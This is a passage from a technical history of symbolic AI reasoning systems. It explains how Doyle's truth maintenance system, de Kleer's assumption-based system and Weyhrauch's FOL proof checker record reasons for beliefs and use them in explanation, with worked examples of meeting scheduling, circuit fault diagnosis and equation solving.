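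The backtracker must defeat one of the assumptions. It picks the culprit at random, in this example the room. To defeat an assumption, it gives a new justification to a node in that assumption's outlist. Here it justifies node 4, room 801, with nodes 6 and 1 in the inlist, meaning that the meeting is at 10 and cannot be at 10 in room 813, so it is in room 801. Node 4 comes in, node 3 goes out, and the contradiction goes out with it. The nogood stays in because it never depended on the abandoned assumption.

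Next the problem solver finds that room 801 is unavailable. It creates node 7, another contradiction, with only node 4 in its inlist. Room 801 is no longer an assumption, because the program now has a positive argument for it. The backtracker follows that argument to the nogood and to node 1, the meeting time, which is the only assumption it finds. It creates node 8, a nogood that rules out 10 o'clock. The conditional proof for node 8 removes the time but leaves node 6, so node 8 depends on node 6. The backtracker then uses node 8 to justify node 2, "the meeting is not at 10".

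| Node | Statement | At the start | After the clash with the earlier booking | After the loss of room 801 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At 10 | in | in | out |
| 2 | Not at 10 | out | out | in |
| 3 | Room 813 | in | out | in |
| 4 | Room 801 | out | in | out |
| 5 | Contradiction: at 10 in room 813 | – | out | out |
| 6 | Nogood: 10 o'clock with room 813 | – | in | in |
| 7 | Contradiction: room 801 | – | – | out |
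| 8 | Nogood: 10 o'clock | – | – | in |

Room 813 comes back without any special instruction. The argument for room 801 relied on the meeting being at 10, so it fails when node 1 goes out, and nothing then blocks the original assumption of room 813. The program now has a room but no meeting time, and the problem solver has to propose a new one because these nodes contain no alternative to 10 o'clock.

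The random choice of culprit affects explanation as well as search. If the backtracker had chosen the time as the culprit in the first clash, the program would have reached "room 813, not at 10" at once, and the loss of room 801 would not have affected it. Before that loss, "10 o'clock in room 801" and "room 813 at another time" were both acceptable, and a person might have cared a great deal which one the program chose. If this person asks why the meeting moved to another room, the record contains a sound argument from the time and the nogood. But if the backtracker had chosen the time as the culprit, the record would have contained an equally sound argument for changing the time, based on the room and the nogood. Either way, the explanation presents an arbitrary choice as a deduction, and no record shows that the program could have made the other choice.

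Doyle had a partial remedy. In the 1978 memo he showed how to arrange justifications so that a program tries alternatives in a set order. The program selects an alternative when it is a possible choice, no better alternative is selected and nothing has ruled it out. If a programmer ordered the rooms this way, the justifications could show that the program took room 801 because it had ruled out room 813, which ranked just above it, but not why room 813 ranked higher. By 1990 Doyle and Michael Wellman were complaining that reason maintenance chose its revisions arbitrarily, and they proposed revising plans only when the expected benefit justified it.

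The backtracker also never retracts a premise. It treats every contradiction as the result of an assumption, so if someone mistypes a booking and enters it as a premise, the backtracker will retract an assumption about the time or the room, even though the booking is wrong. If the argument for a contradiction contains no assumptions, the backtracker leaves the contradiction in place. A programmer can open an ordinary deduction to challenge by adding to its outlist a node that represents an objection to the step. The conclusion then counts as an assumption, and the backtracker can defeat it by justifying the objection.

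### Turning arguments into explanations

In his 1977 summary, Doyle promised only the raw material for explanations, and his 1979 paper shows how much work remained. He wrote that long or very detailed arguments are usually unintelligible. His deliberately exaggerated example is a machine that counts the votes in a presidential election. When someone asks why the winner won, the machine cites millions of individual ballots. Every ballot belongs in the argument because the total depends on it, but the answer is useless. A good answer would start with the totals, break them down by state for anyone who asked, and cite individual ballots only in the rare case that someone disputed them.

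Doyle's technique for producing such answers uses conditional proof, which removes chosen items from an argument and keeps everything else. Suppose the node for Ohio's total rests on several million ballots and on the premise that officials certified the counting machines. The programmer creates a second node for the total and justifies it by a conditional proof with the ballots as hypotheses, which removes the ballots from the argument but keeps the certification. If the programmer does the same for every state and makes the national result rest on these summary nodes, a person who asks about the result gets a list of state totals and can still ask about the original Ohio node for more detail. Doyle wrote in the 1978 memo that factoring out details at each level this way gives explanations a hierarchical structure.

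A summary needs slightly more than a conditional proof provides. The conditional proof of Ohio's total shows what would follow if the ballots were as recorded, so it would remain valid even if a court threw the ballots out. A summary of why someone actually won should no longer hold in that case, so it has to depend on the total still being in, while leaving out the details behind the total. Doyle defined a special summarising form of justification for this purpose in his 1979 paper, but his program did not implement it.

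Even with that form in place, most of the work would fall to the programmer, who has to specify which nodes count as detail. The system can't infer this from the argument's structure, because what counts as detail depends on who is asking. In EL's analysis of a circuit, an application of Ohm's law is a detail to an engineer but may be what a student wants to see. The program must also compute the intermediate results that an explanation needs. If the voting machine adds each ballot to a single national count, it has no node for Ohio's total, and subtraction can't produce one. A programmer who wants explanations by state has to make the program count by state, even if a single count would give the same winner.

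Conditional proof can also make an explanation more general. Doyle noted in 1977 that it could remove a result's dependence on the particular quantities used to compute it, just as it removes a total's dependence on particular ballots. If an argument about a circuit holds for any supply voltage, a general explanation is more informative than one given only for 10 V. Here too, someone has to choose which quantities to remove.

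### What the system takes on trust

Every justification in the 1979 system has an internal form, either a support list or a conditional proof, and an external form, which belongs to the problem solver. The external form is for use in explanations, like the informant in Forbus and de Kleer's records, and the system never examines it.

In the meeting example, if someone asks why the meeting is not at 10, the records lead from node 2 to the two nogoods and stop at node 6, which records that 10 o'clock and room 813 cannot go together. The real reason, the earlier booking, does not appear anywhere, because the problem solver listed only the time and the room when it reported the contradiction. For the same reason, cancelling the booking changes nothing. If the problem solver had created a node for the booking and added it to the inlist of node 5, the conditional proof would have kept the booking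 when it removed the two assumptions, and node 6 would have depended on it. Cancelling the booking would then have made both nogoods go out, and the meeting would have returned to 10 o'clock in room 813.

The assumptions are just as bare. Nodes 1 and 3 have empty inlists, so the only available answer to "why room 813?" is that the program had no reason to choose room 801. There may be a better reason, such as the organiser's office being next door. It would belong in the assumption's inlist, but the system accepts the assumption without it. Doyle's system does guarantee that every belief follows, without circularity, from the reasons the system has been given, which a printed list of steps does not.

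### Whether to keep reasons at all

Philosophers objected to the whole approach. On a foundations theory of belief, a rational person holds a belief only if a satisfactory reason supports it, and the chain of reasons ends in beliefs that need no further support. On a coherence theory, a person keeps a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with their other beliefs, and changes their beliefs as little as possible when they learn something new. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), and Gärdenfors, in *The dynamics of belief systems* (2011, first published in 1990), both favoured coherence and took Doyle's system as a leading example of the foundations approach.

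Their psychological evidence came from experiments in which people kept a belief after learning that the original evidence for it was worthless. Harman concluded that people do not keep track of what supports what, so they cannot tell when new information undermines an old belief. He also thought they should not try, because if rationality required it, most of what people believe would be irrational, since they have forgotten where they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* links this persistence to limited memory and the mental effort of changing one's mind. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012), however, defends the intuitive view that keeping such a belief is irrational and offers a different explanation of the experiments.

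In his 1992 reply, Doyle concedes that his system matches human behaviour poorly. He argues that most work of this kind aims at useful mechanisms, and that people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it helps them do better. This answer is sufficient for an engineer, since people may want a machine that records reasons because they forget their own. But Doyle also claimed in the 1979 paper that rational thought consists in finding reasons, and Harman's objection still applies to that claim.

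Harman also objected that a foundations theory is not conservative enough, because it requires people to give up beliefs that nothing has challenged. Doyle answered that a program could be conservative in this way too. Whenever the program first adopts a belief, it adds a second justification with an empty inlist and an outlist containing a node that represents a direct challenge to the belief. The belief then survives the loss of its original grounds. This works as belief revision, but a user who later asks for the reason would learn only that nobody had directly challenged the belief.

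Gärdenfors's main objection was that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the benefits much smaller, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors gave no analysis to support this and made no comparison with his own method. When no justification has an outlist, updating takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. With outlists, the worst case in a typical system is exponential. Gärdenfors favoured the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It ranks beliefs by "entrenchment", meaning how reluctant a person should be to give them up, and using such a ranking can take exponential time even if the ranking never changes. Doyle could not say exactly how much computation it takes to update the ranking. He argued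 only that if the ranking contained everything the reasons contain, updating it could hardly take much less computation than updating the reasons.

Both sides of this argument consider mainly how much work it takes to revise beliefs. If a program also has to explain its beliefs, recorded justifications are useful even when no belief is withdrawn. But Gärdenfors argued that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment already contains the reasons for them, so the program doesn't need to store those reasons separately.

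In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that a man called Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. The person then gives up the belief that it is raining. That belief is equivalent to two weaker statements combined: "Oscar wears his hat only if it is raining" and "if it is not raining, Oscar wears his hat". The person must therefore give up at least one of them. If the first is more entrenched, the person must give up the second, and with it the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the second is more entrenched, the person can keep the belief about the hat. The ranking therefore shows whether the rain was the person's only reason to believe that Oscar was wearing his hat. Gärdenfors generalizes this with a definition from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second.

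This definition has two serious weaknesses as a source of explanations. Gärdenfors admitted that reasons so defined can run in a circle, so a user who kept asking "why?" might never reach a starting point. Doyle added that the definition fails when a belief has several independent reasons. Suppose rain and cold would each lead Oscar to wear his hat, and it is both raining and cold. Giving up either belief leaves the belief about the hat in place, so neither the rain nor the cold counts as a reason for it. Doyle's system would store two justifications. It would also keep the justification from rain to hat when it held neither belief, which is useful to a program that has to work out what would follow if it rained.

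The dispute over which theory is more powerful ended roughly in a draw. Doyle had suggested that each approach might be able to encode the other, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* went further, presenting a proof that the two are mathematically equivalent. This equivalence concerns which revisions the theories can describe. A list of reasons is still easier to read than an entrenchment ranking, and a programmer who has just derived a new fact already has the antecedents at hand. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual coherence reading of the AGM theory is untenable, because the theory represents beliefs as a set that contains all its own logical consequences and so ignores the difference between derived beliefs and the rest, a difference that a justification record preserves.

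Doyle's most useful reply was probably to separate recording reasons from having to act on them. A program can store its reasons for explanation, or for recomputing results, and still keep a belief after its recorded reason has failed. His work with Wellman used reasons to revise beliefs only when it was convenient. This changes what a recorded reason can explain. In the 1979 system, a belief is in because of its supporting justification, and if that justification fails, the belief needs another to stay in. In the looser system, a stored reason may explain how the program first came to a belief but not why it still holds it.

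## De Kleer's assumption-based system: tracing a conclusion to its smallest sets of assumptions

Because Doyle's system keeps one set of beliefs at a time, a program using it cannot compare two consistent alternatives, such as the two possible arrangements for the meeting. Johan de Kleer, who had worked on AMORD with Doyle, found this unworkable for his programs. One of them, LOCAL, looked for broken components in electronic circuits by assuming that every component worked and calculating what the circuit should do. A broken component led to contradictory predictions, and LOCAL needed to keep these side by side because it used their disagreement as evidence of where the fault lay.

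*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposes a system that labels each fact with the smallest sets of assumptions that lead to it. The system has no current set of beliefs, and it leaves incompatible facts in the database together.

### Problems with a single set of beliefs

When two assumptions conflict, Doyle's system drops one of them, which de Kleer thought overzealous. If A and B conflict, a program should avoid conclusions that depend on both, but whatever follows from A alone or from B alone may still be useful. Changing an assumption temporarily is also difficult. The only direct way is to introduce a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards, and it has no way to specify an earlier state to return to.

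Stored records also saved less work than one might expect. In an example from de Kleer's paper, x and y can each be 1 or 2, they are either equal or unequal, and the program has to compute two large factorials, of 1000xy and of 100xy. Suppose it starts with x = 1, y = 1 and "x and y are unequal". It computes the first factorial, then detects the contradiction and abandons that combination. When it later tries x = 1 and y = 1 with "x and y are equal", it can retrieve the first factorial from its records, but it never computed the second. It must either run its rules again or work out which ones it left unfinished. In de Kleer's system, the contradiction rules out only the three assumptions together, so work on x = 1 and y = 1 continues without interruption.

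De Kleer also complained that in Doyle's system, a fact can be an assumption at one moment and a derived conclusion the next, depending on which justification currently supports it. This complaint matters more for explanation, because a program that often traces its conclusions back to their assumptions gets results that change as it works.

### Environments, labels and nogoods

De Kleer's justifications have no outlist, so a default such as "birds fly" becomes an explicit assumption. An environment is a set of assumptions. A fact n holds in environment E if it follows from E and the recorded justifications, J, which de Kleer writes as E, J ⊢ n. A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.

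The label of a fact is a set of environments with four properties:

- It is consistent, so it contains no nogoods.
- It is sound, so the fact follows from every environment in it.
- It is complete, so any other consistent environment that yields the fact contains one of those in the label.
- It is minimal, so no environment in it contains another.

To find out whether a fact holds in some consistent environment, a program only has to check whether that environment contains one from the fact's label. Labels can look like this:

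| Label | When the fact holds |
|---|---|
| { { } } | always, because it needs no assumptions |
| { {P} } | if P holds |
| { {P, Q}, {R} } | if P and Q both hold, or if R does |
| { } | in no consistent environment found so far |

When a rule fires, the system combines the labels of its antecedents. De Kleer's worked example has five assumptions, which we can call P, Q, R, S and T, and one nogood, {P, Q, T}. The fact x + y = 1 has the label {P, Q}, {Q, R, S}, and the fact x = 1 has the label {P, R}, {S, T}. From these two facts the problem solver deduces that y = 0. The system takes one environment from each antecedent in every possible way, and forms the union of each pair:

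| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Union | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P, Q} | {P, R} | {P, Q, R} | kept |
| {P, Q} | {S, T} | {P, Q, S, T} | removed, because it contains the nogood |
| {Q, R, S} | {P, R} | {P, Q, R, S} | removed, because it contains {P, Q, R} |
| {Q, R, S} | {S, T} | {Q, R, S, T} | kept |

The label of y = 0 therefore contains two environments, {P, Q, R} and {Q, R, S, T}. If a fact has several justifications, the system pools the environments from all of them before it removes any. If a fact's label has changed, the system updates every fact that depends on it. If the consequent is a contradiction, its environments become nogoods, and the system deletes them and all sets containing any of them from every label.

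De Kleer's system needs no special treatment for circular support. If a follows from b and b follows from a, both labels stay empty until one of the facts has other support. An environment passed around the loop returns unchanged or larger, so the system discards it. Doyle's system had to erase and rebuild labels to keep facts from supporting each other in a circle.

But the system no longer determines what the program believes. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) gives the example of a bird called Opus, whom somebody pushes into the Grand Canyon. By default Opus flies, so he lives. The program is then told that Opus is a penguin, and by another default he doesn't fly. The system records that the two defaults cannot hold together, but the label on "Opus lives" is still the first default. The problem solver has to choose between the defaults,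 and the label doesn't record the reason for its choice.

### Two to the power n

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so 20 assumptions give about a million. But de Kleer claimed that his system was practical with 1,000 assumptions. The system avoids listing every environment by recording only the smallest ones that yield a fact and the smallest that yield a contradiction, called nogoods. Each of these stands for all the larger environments that contain it. A nogood of two assumptions therefore rules out every environment that contains both, which is a quarter of the total.

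This works well when contradictions involve few assumptions, as de Kleer found they usually did, but labels can still be large. If any five of ten assumptions are enough to establish a fact, its minimal label has 252 environments. De Kleer argued that such problems are hard to construct. To make the system consider all 2ⁿ environments, he said, someone would have to do a comparable amount of work setting up the problem, choose a problem with that many solutions, or contrive the justifications cleverly.

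He also made each operation fast. The program stores an environment as a string of bits, one for each assumption, so a computer can form a union or test for a subset with its basic instructions. It keeps one copy of each environment, checks it against the nogoods once, and stores conflicts between pairs of assumptions in a special, faster way. It also discards assumptions that no longer matter, typically about 30% of them in de Kleer's experience.

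Mason had less success with de Kleer's design, although her task was the kind he had in mind. Her program interpreted signals using chains of inference no longer than about ten steps, and she wanted every possible interpretation. Her first version, closely modelled on his system, "ran like a snail", and measurements showed that it spent most of its time manipulating dependency information. It became fast enough after she simplified the records and left out several of the optimisations. She expected a system like de Kleer's to create more work than it saved on problems that need only one or a few solutions. De Kleer agreed that his system was built to find all solutions and that restricting it to fewer took extra work.

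### Three multipliers and two adders

The system is well suited to troubleshooting, which requires considering every possible fault. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program built for this purpose, the general diagnostic engine, which starts from a description of how a device should work. This approach, called model-based diagnosis, needs no list of the ways components can fail, because a component counts as broken if its behaviour doesn't match its description.

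Their example is a circuit with inputs A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Three multipliers, M1 to M3, feed two adders, A1 and A2:

| Component | Calculation | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A × C | X = 6 |
| M2 | B × D | Y = 6 |
| M3 | C × E | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12. The engine assumes separately that each component works, and it treats the inputs and measurements as premises.

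The prediction F = 12 assumed that M1, M2 and A1 were all working. F is actually 10, so at least one of them is faulty. The set {A1, M1, M2} is therefore a nogood, which de Kleer and Williams call a conflict. It is minimal because the prediction needs all three assumptions.

G matched its prediction, but it still leads to a second conflict because the engine can also calculate backwards from F. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 works too, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, Z is 6 and G must be 4 + 6 = 10. The measured value of G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. M2 is not in the set because this calculation never uses M2's description.

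A diagnosis is a set of broken components that accounts for every conflict, so it must include at least one component from each. The first conflict leaves three possibilities: A1, M1 or M2. A1 and M1 are also in the second conflict, so either one alone is enough. M2 is not, so it needs a partner from the second conflict. Pairing it with A1 or M1 adds nothing, since each of those is already a diagnosis alone, which leaves A2 and M3. The minimal diagnoses, matching those in the paper, are:

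| Broken components | How they could produce F = 10 and G = 12 |
|---|---|
| A1 | A1 gives 10 for 6 + 6 |
| M1 | M1 gives 4, so F = 4 + 6 |
| A2 and M2 | M2 gives 4, so F = 6 + 4, and A2 gives 12 for 4 + 6 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so F = 6 + 4 and G = 4 + 8 |

Any larger set containing one of these is also possible. Earlier troubleshooting programs mostly assumed a single fault and would have considered only A1 and M1. Five components allow 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and each extra component doubles the number. De Kleer and Williams found, however, that in practice the work tended to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. In the worst case it still grows exponentially, and for very large devices they suggested grouping components into modules.

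The labels also help to choose the next measurement. After the two readings, the intermediate values have these labels:

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| X = 4 | {A1, M2}, {A1, A2, M3} |
| X = 6 | {M1} |
| Y = 4 | {A1, M1} |
| Y = 6 | {M2}, {A2, M3} |
| Z = 6 | {M3}, {A2, M2} |
| Z = 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

If X is measured as 4, every environment in the label of X = 6 becomes a conflict, so M1 must be broken. If X is measured as 6, both environments for X = 4 become conflicts, and a fault in M1 alone can no longer explain the readings. The engine makes this comparison for each point in the circuit and selects the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty about the diagnosis. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. If each component fails independently with probability 0.01, then after the two readings there is a 0.478 probability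 that only A1 is broken and the same probability that only M1 is. X is by far the best place to measure because its value distinguishes between these two diagnoses.

The most probable diagnosis can be wrong. In one of the paper's trials, M2 and A2 were both broken, and their errors cancelled out at G. After X was measured as 6, the engine gave a probability of 0.942 to the diagnosis that only A1 was broken, although A1 was working. Measuring Y as 4 showed that M2 and at least one other component were broken. Measuring Z as 6 then raised the probability of the correct pair to 0.970.

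### What a label can explain

The label for Y = 6 shows a user that the conclusion follows if M2 works, or if A2 and M3 both do. It also shows that if someone withdrew the assumption that M2 works, Y = 6 would still follow from the assumptions about A2 and M3. The label does not depend on the order in which the justifications arrived, unlike the single argument that Doyle's system would give. Software for reasoning with ontologies later used similar minimal sets to explain its conclusions.

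A label leaves out the steps, however. It shows that Y = 4 depends on A1 and M1, but the user needs the justifications to see that the program subtracted 6 from 10. The label also leaves out premises. Y = 4 depends on the reading F = 10, but the label omits F because the engine treats measurements as given. A technician who suspects a misread meter gets no help from the label unless the programmer has made "this reading is correct" an assumption. The programmer has to decide this early because, as de Kleer warns, removing a justification directly can mean restoring old nogoods and revising labels throughout the database.

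A label is likewise complete only for the inferences that the problem solver has reported. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter, a component that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, with a rule that predicts its output from its input but not the reverse. The engine then cannot infer the input from a measured output. Missing inferences of this kind cannot make the engine reject a correct diagnosis, but they can make it keep false ones that it should have ruled out.

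The labels explain the circuit much better than they explain the program. They don't depend on the order of work, so nobody could tell from them which route a program took to reach them. De Kleer and Williams's engine runs rules with smaller supporting environments first so that it finds minimal conflicts. It also looks only one measurement ahead, because planning whole sequences would take too much computation. These are good reasons, but they are explained in the paper and not recorded in the database.

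The record also omits the choice of model. In troubleshooting, the engine treats its description of the circuit as correct and attributes every discrepancy to a broken part. If stray solder joins two wires and the programmer hasn't included the absence of short circuits as an assumption, the engine will diagnose a broken multiplier or adder. It will also accept M1 as a diagnosis without checking whether a broken multiplier could turn 3 × 2 into 4. SOPHIE, an earlier program de Kleer had worked on, listed all the ways each component could fail and could rule out a component if none of them matched the readings. The newer engine has no such list, so its explanation for the 10 at F may be a fault that no real multiplier could have.

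## FOL: a logic system in which every fact carries the reason for asserting it

Richard Weyhrauch began FOL at Stanford in 1972 and named it after first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". The user chooses each inference, and the program either carries it out, recording the reason as it adds the result, or rejects it. By contrast, the truth maintenance systems of Doyle and de Kleer store whatever inferences a problem solver reports and cannot check them.

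### Advice about the stock market

Weyhrauch (1978) wanted FOL, a proof checker, to hold a conversation. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning*, he wrote that people tend to imagine a proof checker as a machine that reads a finished proof and answers yes or no, a picture he called "all wrong". He doubted that people would ever depend on a computer that gave only a one-bit answer. If someone asked a program for investment advice and it replied, "Sell everything you own and buy stock in FOL Incorporated," most people would want to know why it made that choice, what theory of price behaviour it used, and why that theory is better than throwing darts at a list of shares.

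The program can answer the first question from its record of the derivation, and the second by listing the general statements that the derivation started from. To answer the third, it would have to give a rationale, which means reasoning about its theory of prices as well as using it. Weyhrauch hoped to make this possible by giving FOL a second theory that describes the first.

A conversation with FOL begins with declarations, which set the vocabulary. The user then states axioms, which the user and the system both take as true, and the rest of the conversation is spent working out what follows from them. All of it is in logical notation, since Weyhrauch left natural language aside.

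### Socrates with dependency numbers

*An FOL Primer* opens with the syllogism about Socrates, as Filman and Weyhrauch (1976) thought that even people who had never studied logic would understand it. The user declares Socrates as the name of an individual, MAN and MORTAL as properties and x as a variable, and then types five commands. In English, the result is:

| Line | Statement | Command | Depends on |
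|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Socrates is a man, and all men are mortal | ASSUME | 1 |
| 2 | All men are mortal | TAUT, from line 1 | 1 |
| 3 | If Socrates is a man, he is mortal | apply line 2 to Socrates | 1 |
| 4 | Socrates is mortal | TAUT, from lines 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 5 | If Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, then Socrates is mortal | turn the assumption in line 1 into a condition on line 4 | none |

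TAUT checks whether a statement follows from the cited lines using only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The last column lists, by number, the assumptions each line depends on, and an assumption depends on itself. Line 5 depends on no assumptions because it includes the assumption as its "if" clause.

The numbers don't separate assumptions that the user makes in a single line. Here the user assumed in one line both that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal. Line 2 contains only the second claim, but it is listed as depending on both. If the user had entered them as two separate assumptions, line 2 would have depended only on the second.

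FOL also relies on these numbers to keep its logic sound. If someone assumes that a number n satisfies n + 2 = 7 and derives n = 5, it would be wrong to conclude that every number is 5. FOL blocks this step because n appears in an assumption that the result depends on. Unlike Doyle's system, FOL does not use these records to revise beliefs. Its CANCEL command removes a line and all the lines after it, including any that did not depend on it.

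In the 1980 published version of his paper, Weyhrauch explained that a fact in FOL includes a sentence, the reason for asserting it, and the facts it depends on. *A Users Manual for FOL* (Weyhrauch 1977) says that the name of a fact specifies both a formula and how that formula entered the derivation. A user types "1" to refer to the first fact and "1:" to refer only to its formula. FOL will not accept a formula where a command needs a fact, so a user cannot apply a rule to "all men are mortal" until that sentence has entered the proof with a reason for asserting it.

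### Declarations and axioms

FOL records less about the first two stages of the conversation. For a declared symbol, it stores what kind of symbol it is, how many arguments it takes, and which sorts of object it applies to, but not the reason for declaring it. Some declarations state facts, yet all of them are permanent, which seems harmless only for those that just set up a vocabulary.

A user can declare, for example, that chess pieces are a more general sort than white pieces. *FOL*, the first manual (Weyhrauch and Thomas, 1974), explains that this is equivalent to an axiom saying that every white piece is a chess piece. The axiom never appears explicitly, but the rules for "all" and "some" behave as if it did. If the user proves something about all chess pieces and applies it to a white bishop, the conclusion's dependency numbers do not show that it rests partly on the declaration.

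A command can cite an axiom by name, just as it cites a line by number, so the immediate reason for a step can include an axiom. But FOL leaves axioms out of the dependency numbers and the printed proof. If the user had entered the two premises about Socrates as axioms, "Socrates is mortal" would have appeared with no dependencies, as if it were a truth of logic.

Weyhrauch and Thomas acknowledged that every proof "tacitly depends on a set of AXIOMs", and they expected to change this when FOL had a way to create theorems. They warned users to be careful, because FOL had no command for removing an axiom and did not check whether the axioms were consistent. A user who found a mistake in an axiom would have had to go back through the commands to find which results relied on it. In Doyle's system, the user could have found this in the justification records.

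### Solving an equation twice

Weyhrauch used the equation n + 2 = 7 to compare two ways of reaching a conclusion. One is to derive the answer step by step from general facts about numbers. Suppose the axioms include SUBTRACT, which states that if two numbers are equal, they remain equal when the same number is subtracted from both, and CANCEL, which states that adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing. A proof in FOL's style could then run as follows:

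| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + 2 = 7 | ASSUME | 1 |
| 2 | If n + 2 = 7, then (n + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2 | SUBTRACT, applied to n + 2, 7 and 2 | none |
| 3 | (n + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2 | lines 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (n + 2) − 2 = n | CANCEL, applied to n and 2 | none |
| 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 | SIMPLIFY | none |
| 6 | n = 5 | TAUTEQ, from lines 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 7 | If n + 2 = 7, then n = 5 | turn the assumption in line 1 into a condition on line 6 | none |

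SIMPLIFY does arithmetic by running a program, and TAUTEQ is a version of TAUT that can also reason about equality.

The other way uses a metatheory, which is a theory about the formulas and facts of another theory. The objects of arithmetic are numbers, while the objects of its metatheory include equations such as n + 2 = 7. In the metatheory, a user can state that for any fact that is a linear equation with one unknown, a certain procedure gives the solution, and the statement that the unknown equals this solution is a theorem of arithmetic. A reflection principle connects the two theories, so that a statement shown in the metatheory to be a theorem of arithmetic can be asserted in arithmetic itself.

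With this principle available, the user assumes n + 2 = 7 and types one REFLECT command that names the principle, the assumption and the unknown. FOL checks in the metatheory that the assumption is an equation of the right kind, runs the procedure on it, and adds n = 5 to the arithmetic proof as line 2.

The step-by-step proof records a chain of reasons from n = 5 back to SUBTRACT and CANCEL. A beginner who doubts the answer can use it to find the step they do not accept. The REFLECT command records one reason, that the method for linear equations gives n = 5 when applied to line 1. This is probably the better explanation for someone who already knows algebra, because it names the method, which also works for n + 3 = 11. In the longer proof, the reader has to infer the method from the individual steps.

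Doyle had worried that long arguments were unintelligible, and he proposed summarising them afterwards. With REFLECT, the program reaches its conclusion by the short argument, so the user gets a short, faithful explanation. But neither record shows why 2 should be subtracted. In the longer proof, the user chose to apply SUBTRACT to the number 2, and in the shorter one the choice is hidden inside the procedure.

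### The teacher told me

Someone given the short explanation might still ask why they should trust the method. A program could answer by proving the principle in its metatheory. But Weyhrauch was also interested in how a program might learn, and students usually learn to solve equations without seeing a proof that the method works. He thought "the teacher told me" was one reasonable justification for using it.

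This seems right as an account of ordinary knowledge. Most people who can solve n + 2 = 7 could not derive the method from axioms, yet they are still entitled to their answer. A sceptic can also use a record of who asserted something to find out whom to question. But the record is not a rationale, because a student who had misheard the teacher would give the same reason for a method that did not work.

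FOL itself had only a crude way to record such a reason. Users named each axiom they entered and could group several axioms under a shared name. A user could therefore label a group of axioms as the teacher's, but the program would treat this label like any other.

Weyhrauch also proposed that a program produce a full proof only when someone asks for it. This would keep ordinary explanations short and avoid storing thousands of steps that nobody will read. For n + 2 = 7, a program could name the method it used, and write out the longer proof only if the user still had doubts.

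The proposal works well if the user doubts the conclusion, because a proof constructed later can establish that n = 5 just as firmly as one constructed at the time. But if the user wants to know how the program reached its answer, the later proof can be misleading, because it relies on SUBTRACT and CANCEL, which the program never used. And if the program accepted the method only because a teacher said it was correct, it may be unable to produce a proof at all.

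### Steps with nothing inside them

Even without REFLECT, some of FOL's reasons contain very little information. TAUT is a decision procedure, a program that settles every question of a certain kind. The 1977 manual proves in nine lines that if P implies Q and P implies R, then P implies both Q and R, but it says that readers should normally prove this with one TAUT command. The nine-line proof shows where each assumption is introduced and where it is dropped, while the one-line proof records only that TAUT accepted the theorem.

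TAUT gives a new line every assumption of the earlier lines the user cites, whether or not the argument needs them. A user who cites unnecessary lines may therefore make a conclusion appear to depend on irrelevant assumptions.

The primer's second example is a puzzle about three boxes. One contains only black marbles, one only white marbles, and one a mixture, and every box has the wrong label. The solver must work out what each box contains by drawing one marble from the box labelled as mixed. In words, the solution is easy to follow. If the marble is black, that box must contain only black marbles, since its label is wrong. The box labelled white must contain some black marbles, so it is the mixed one, and the remaining box is all white. In FOL, the user prepares twelve lines and then obtains the whole solution with one TAUTEQ command citing them all. The record of that step omits the intermediate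 conclusions that make the solution understandable.

As printed, the twelve lines do not imply the solution. They define "all black" only for the first box, "all white" only for the second, and "mixed" only for the third, so the third box could contain a black marble and still count as the all-white box. Adding the missing definitions would repair the argument. Perhaps the printed example omits some lines, or perhaps the procedure accepted an invalid step. In either case, the recorded reason, a command name and a range of line numbers, does not reveal the problem.

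SIMPLIFY can leave even less of a record. It relies on what Weyhrauch called semantic attachment, in which the user connects a logical symbol to a program written in LISP. If the minus sign is attached to LISP's subtraction program, FOL can find that 7 − 2 = 5 by running that program instead of deriving the result from axioms. FOL checks that the program takes the right number of arguments, but not that it computes the right function. If someone attached the plus sign to a multiplication program, FOL would conclude that 3 + 2 = 6. The attachment is not a line in the proof, so no dependency number can refer to it.

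This omission is often reasonable, since few readers want a derivation of 7 − 2 = 5. Weyhrauch and Thomas also wanted attachment to handle facts about a program's surroundings, which it could compute from a database. If a program reports that a chessboard has a king on a certain square, the natural reason is that it checked the board. Ideally, a record of that reason would also identify the program that checked, but FOL's dependency numbers don't include this information.

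One of FOL's rules also records a slightly inaccurate reason. Suppose a user has shown that some box contains only white marbles, and wants to call that box y. FOL adds a line saying that y is a box of white marbles and, according to the 1974 manual, records that the user assumed it. The line actually came from the earlier statement that such a box exists. FOL corrects the dependency numbers as soon as a later line no longer mentions y, so the logic is sound, but the line about y is still recorded as an assumption.

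### Guarantees without stored proofs

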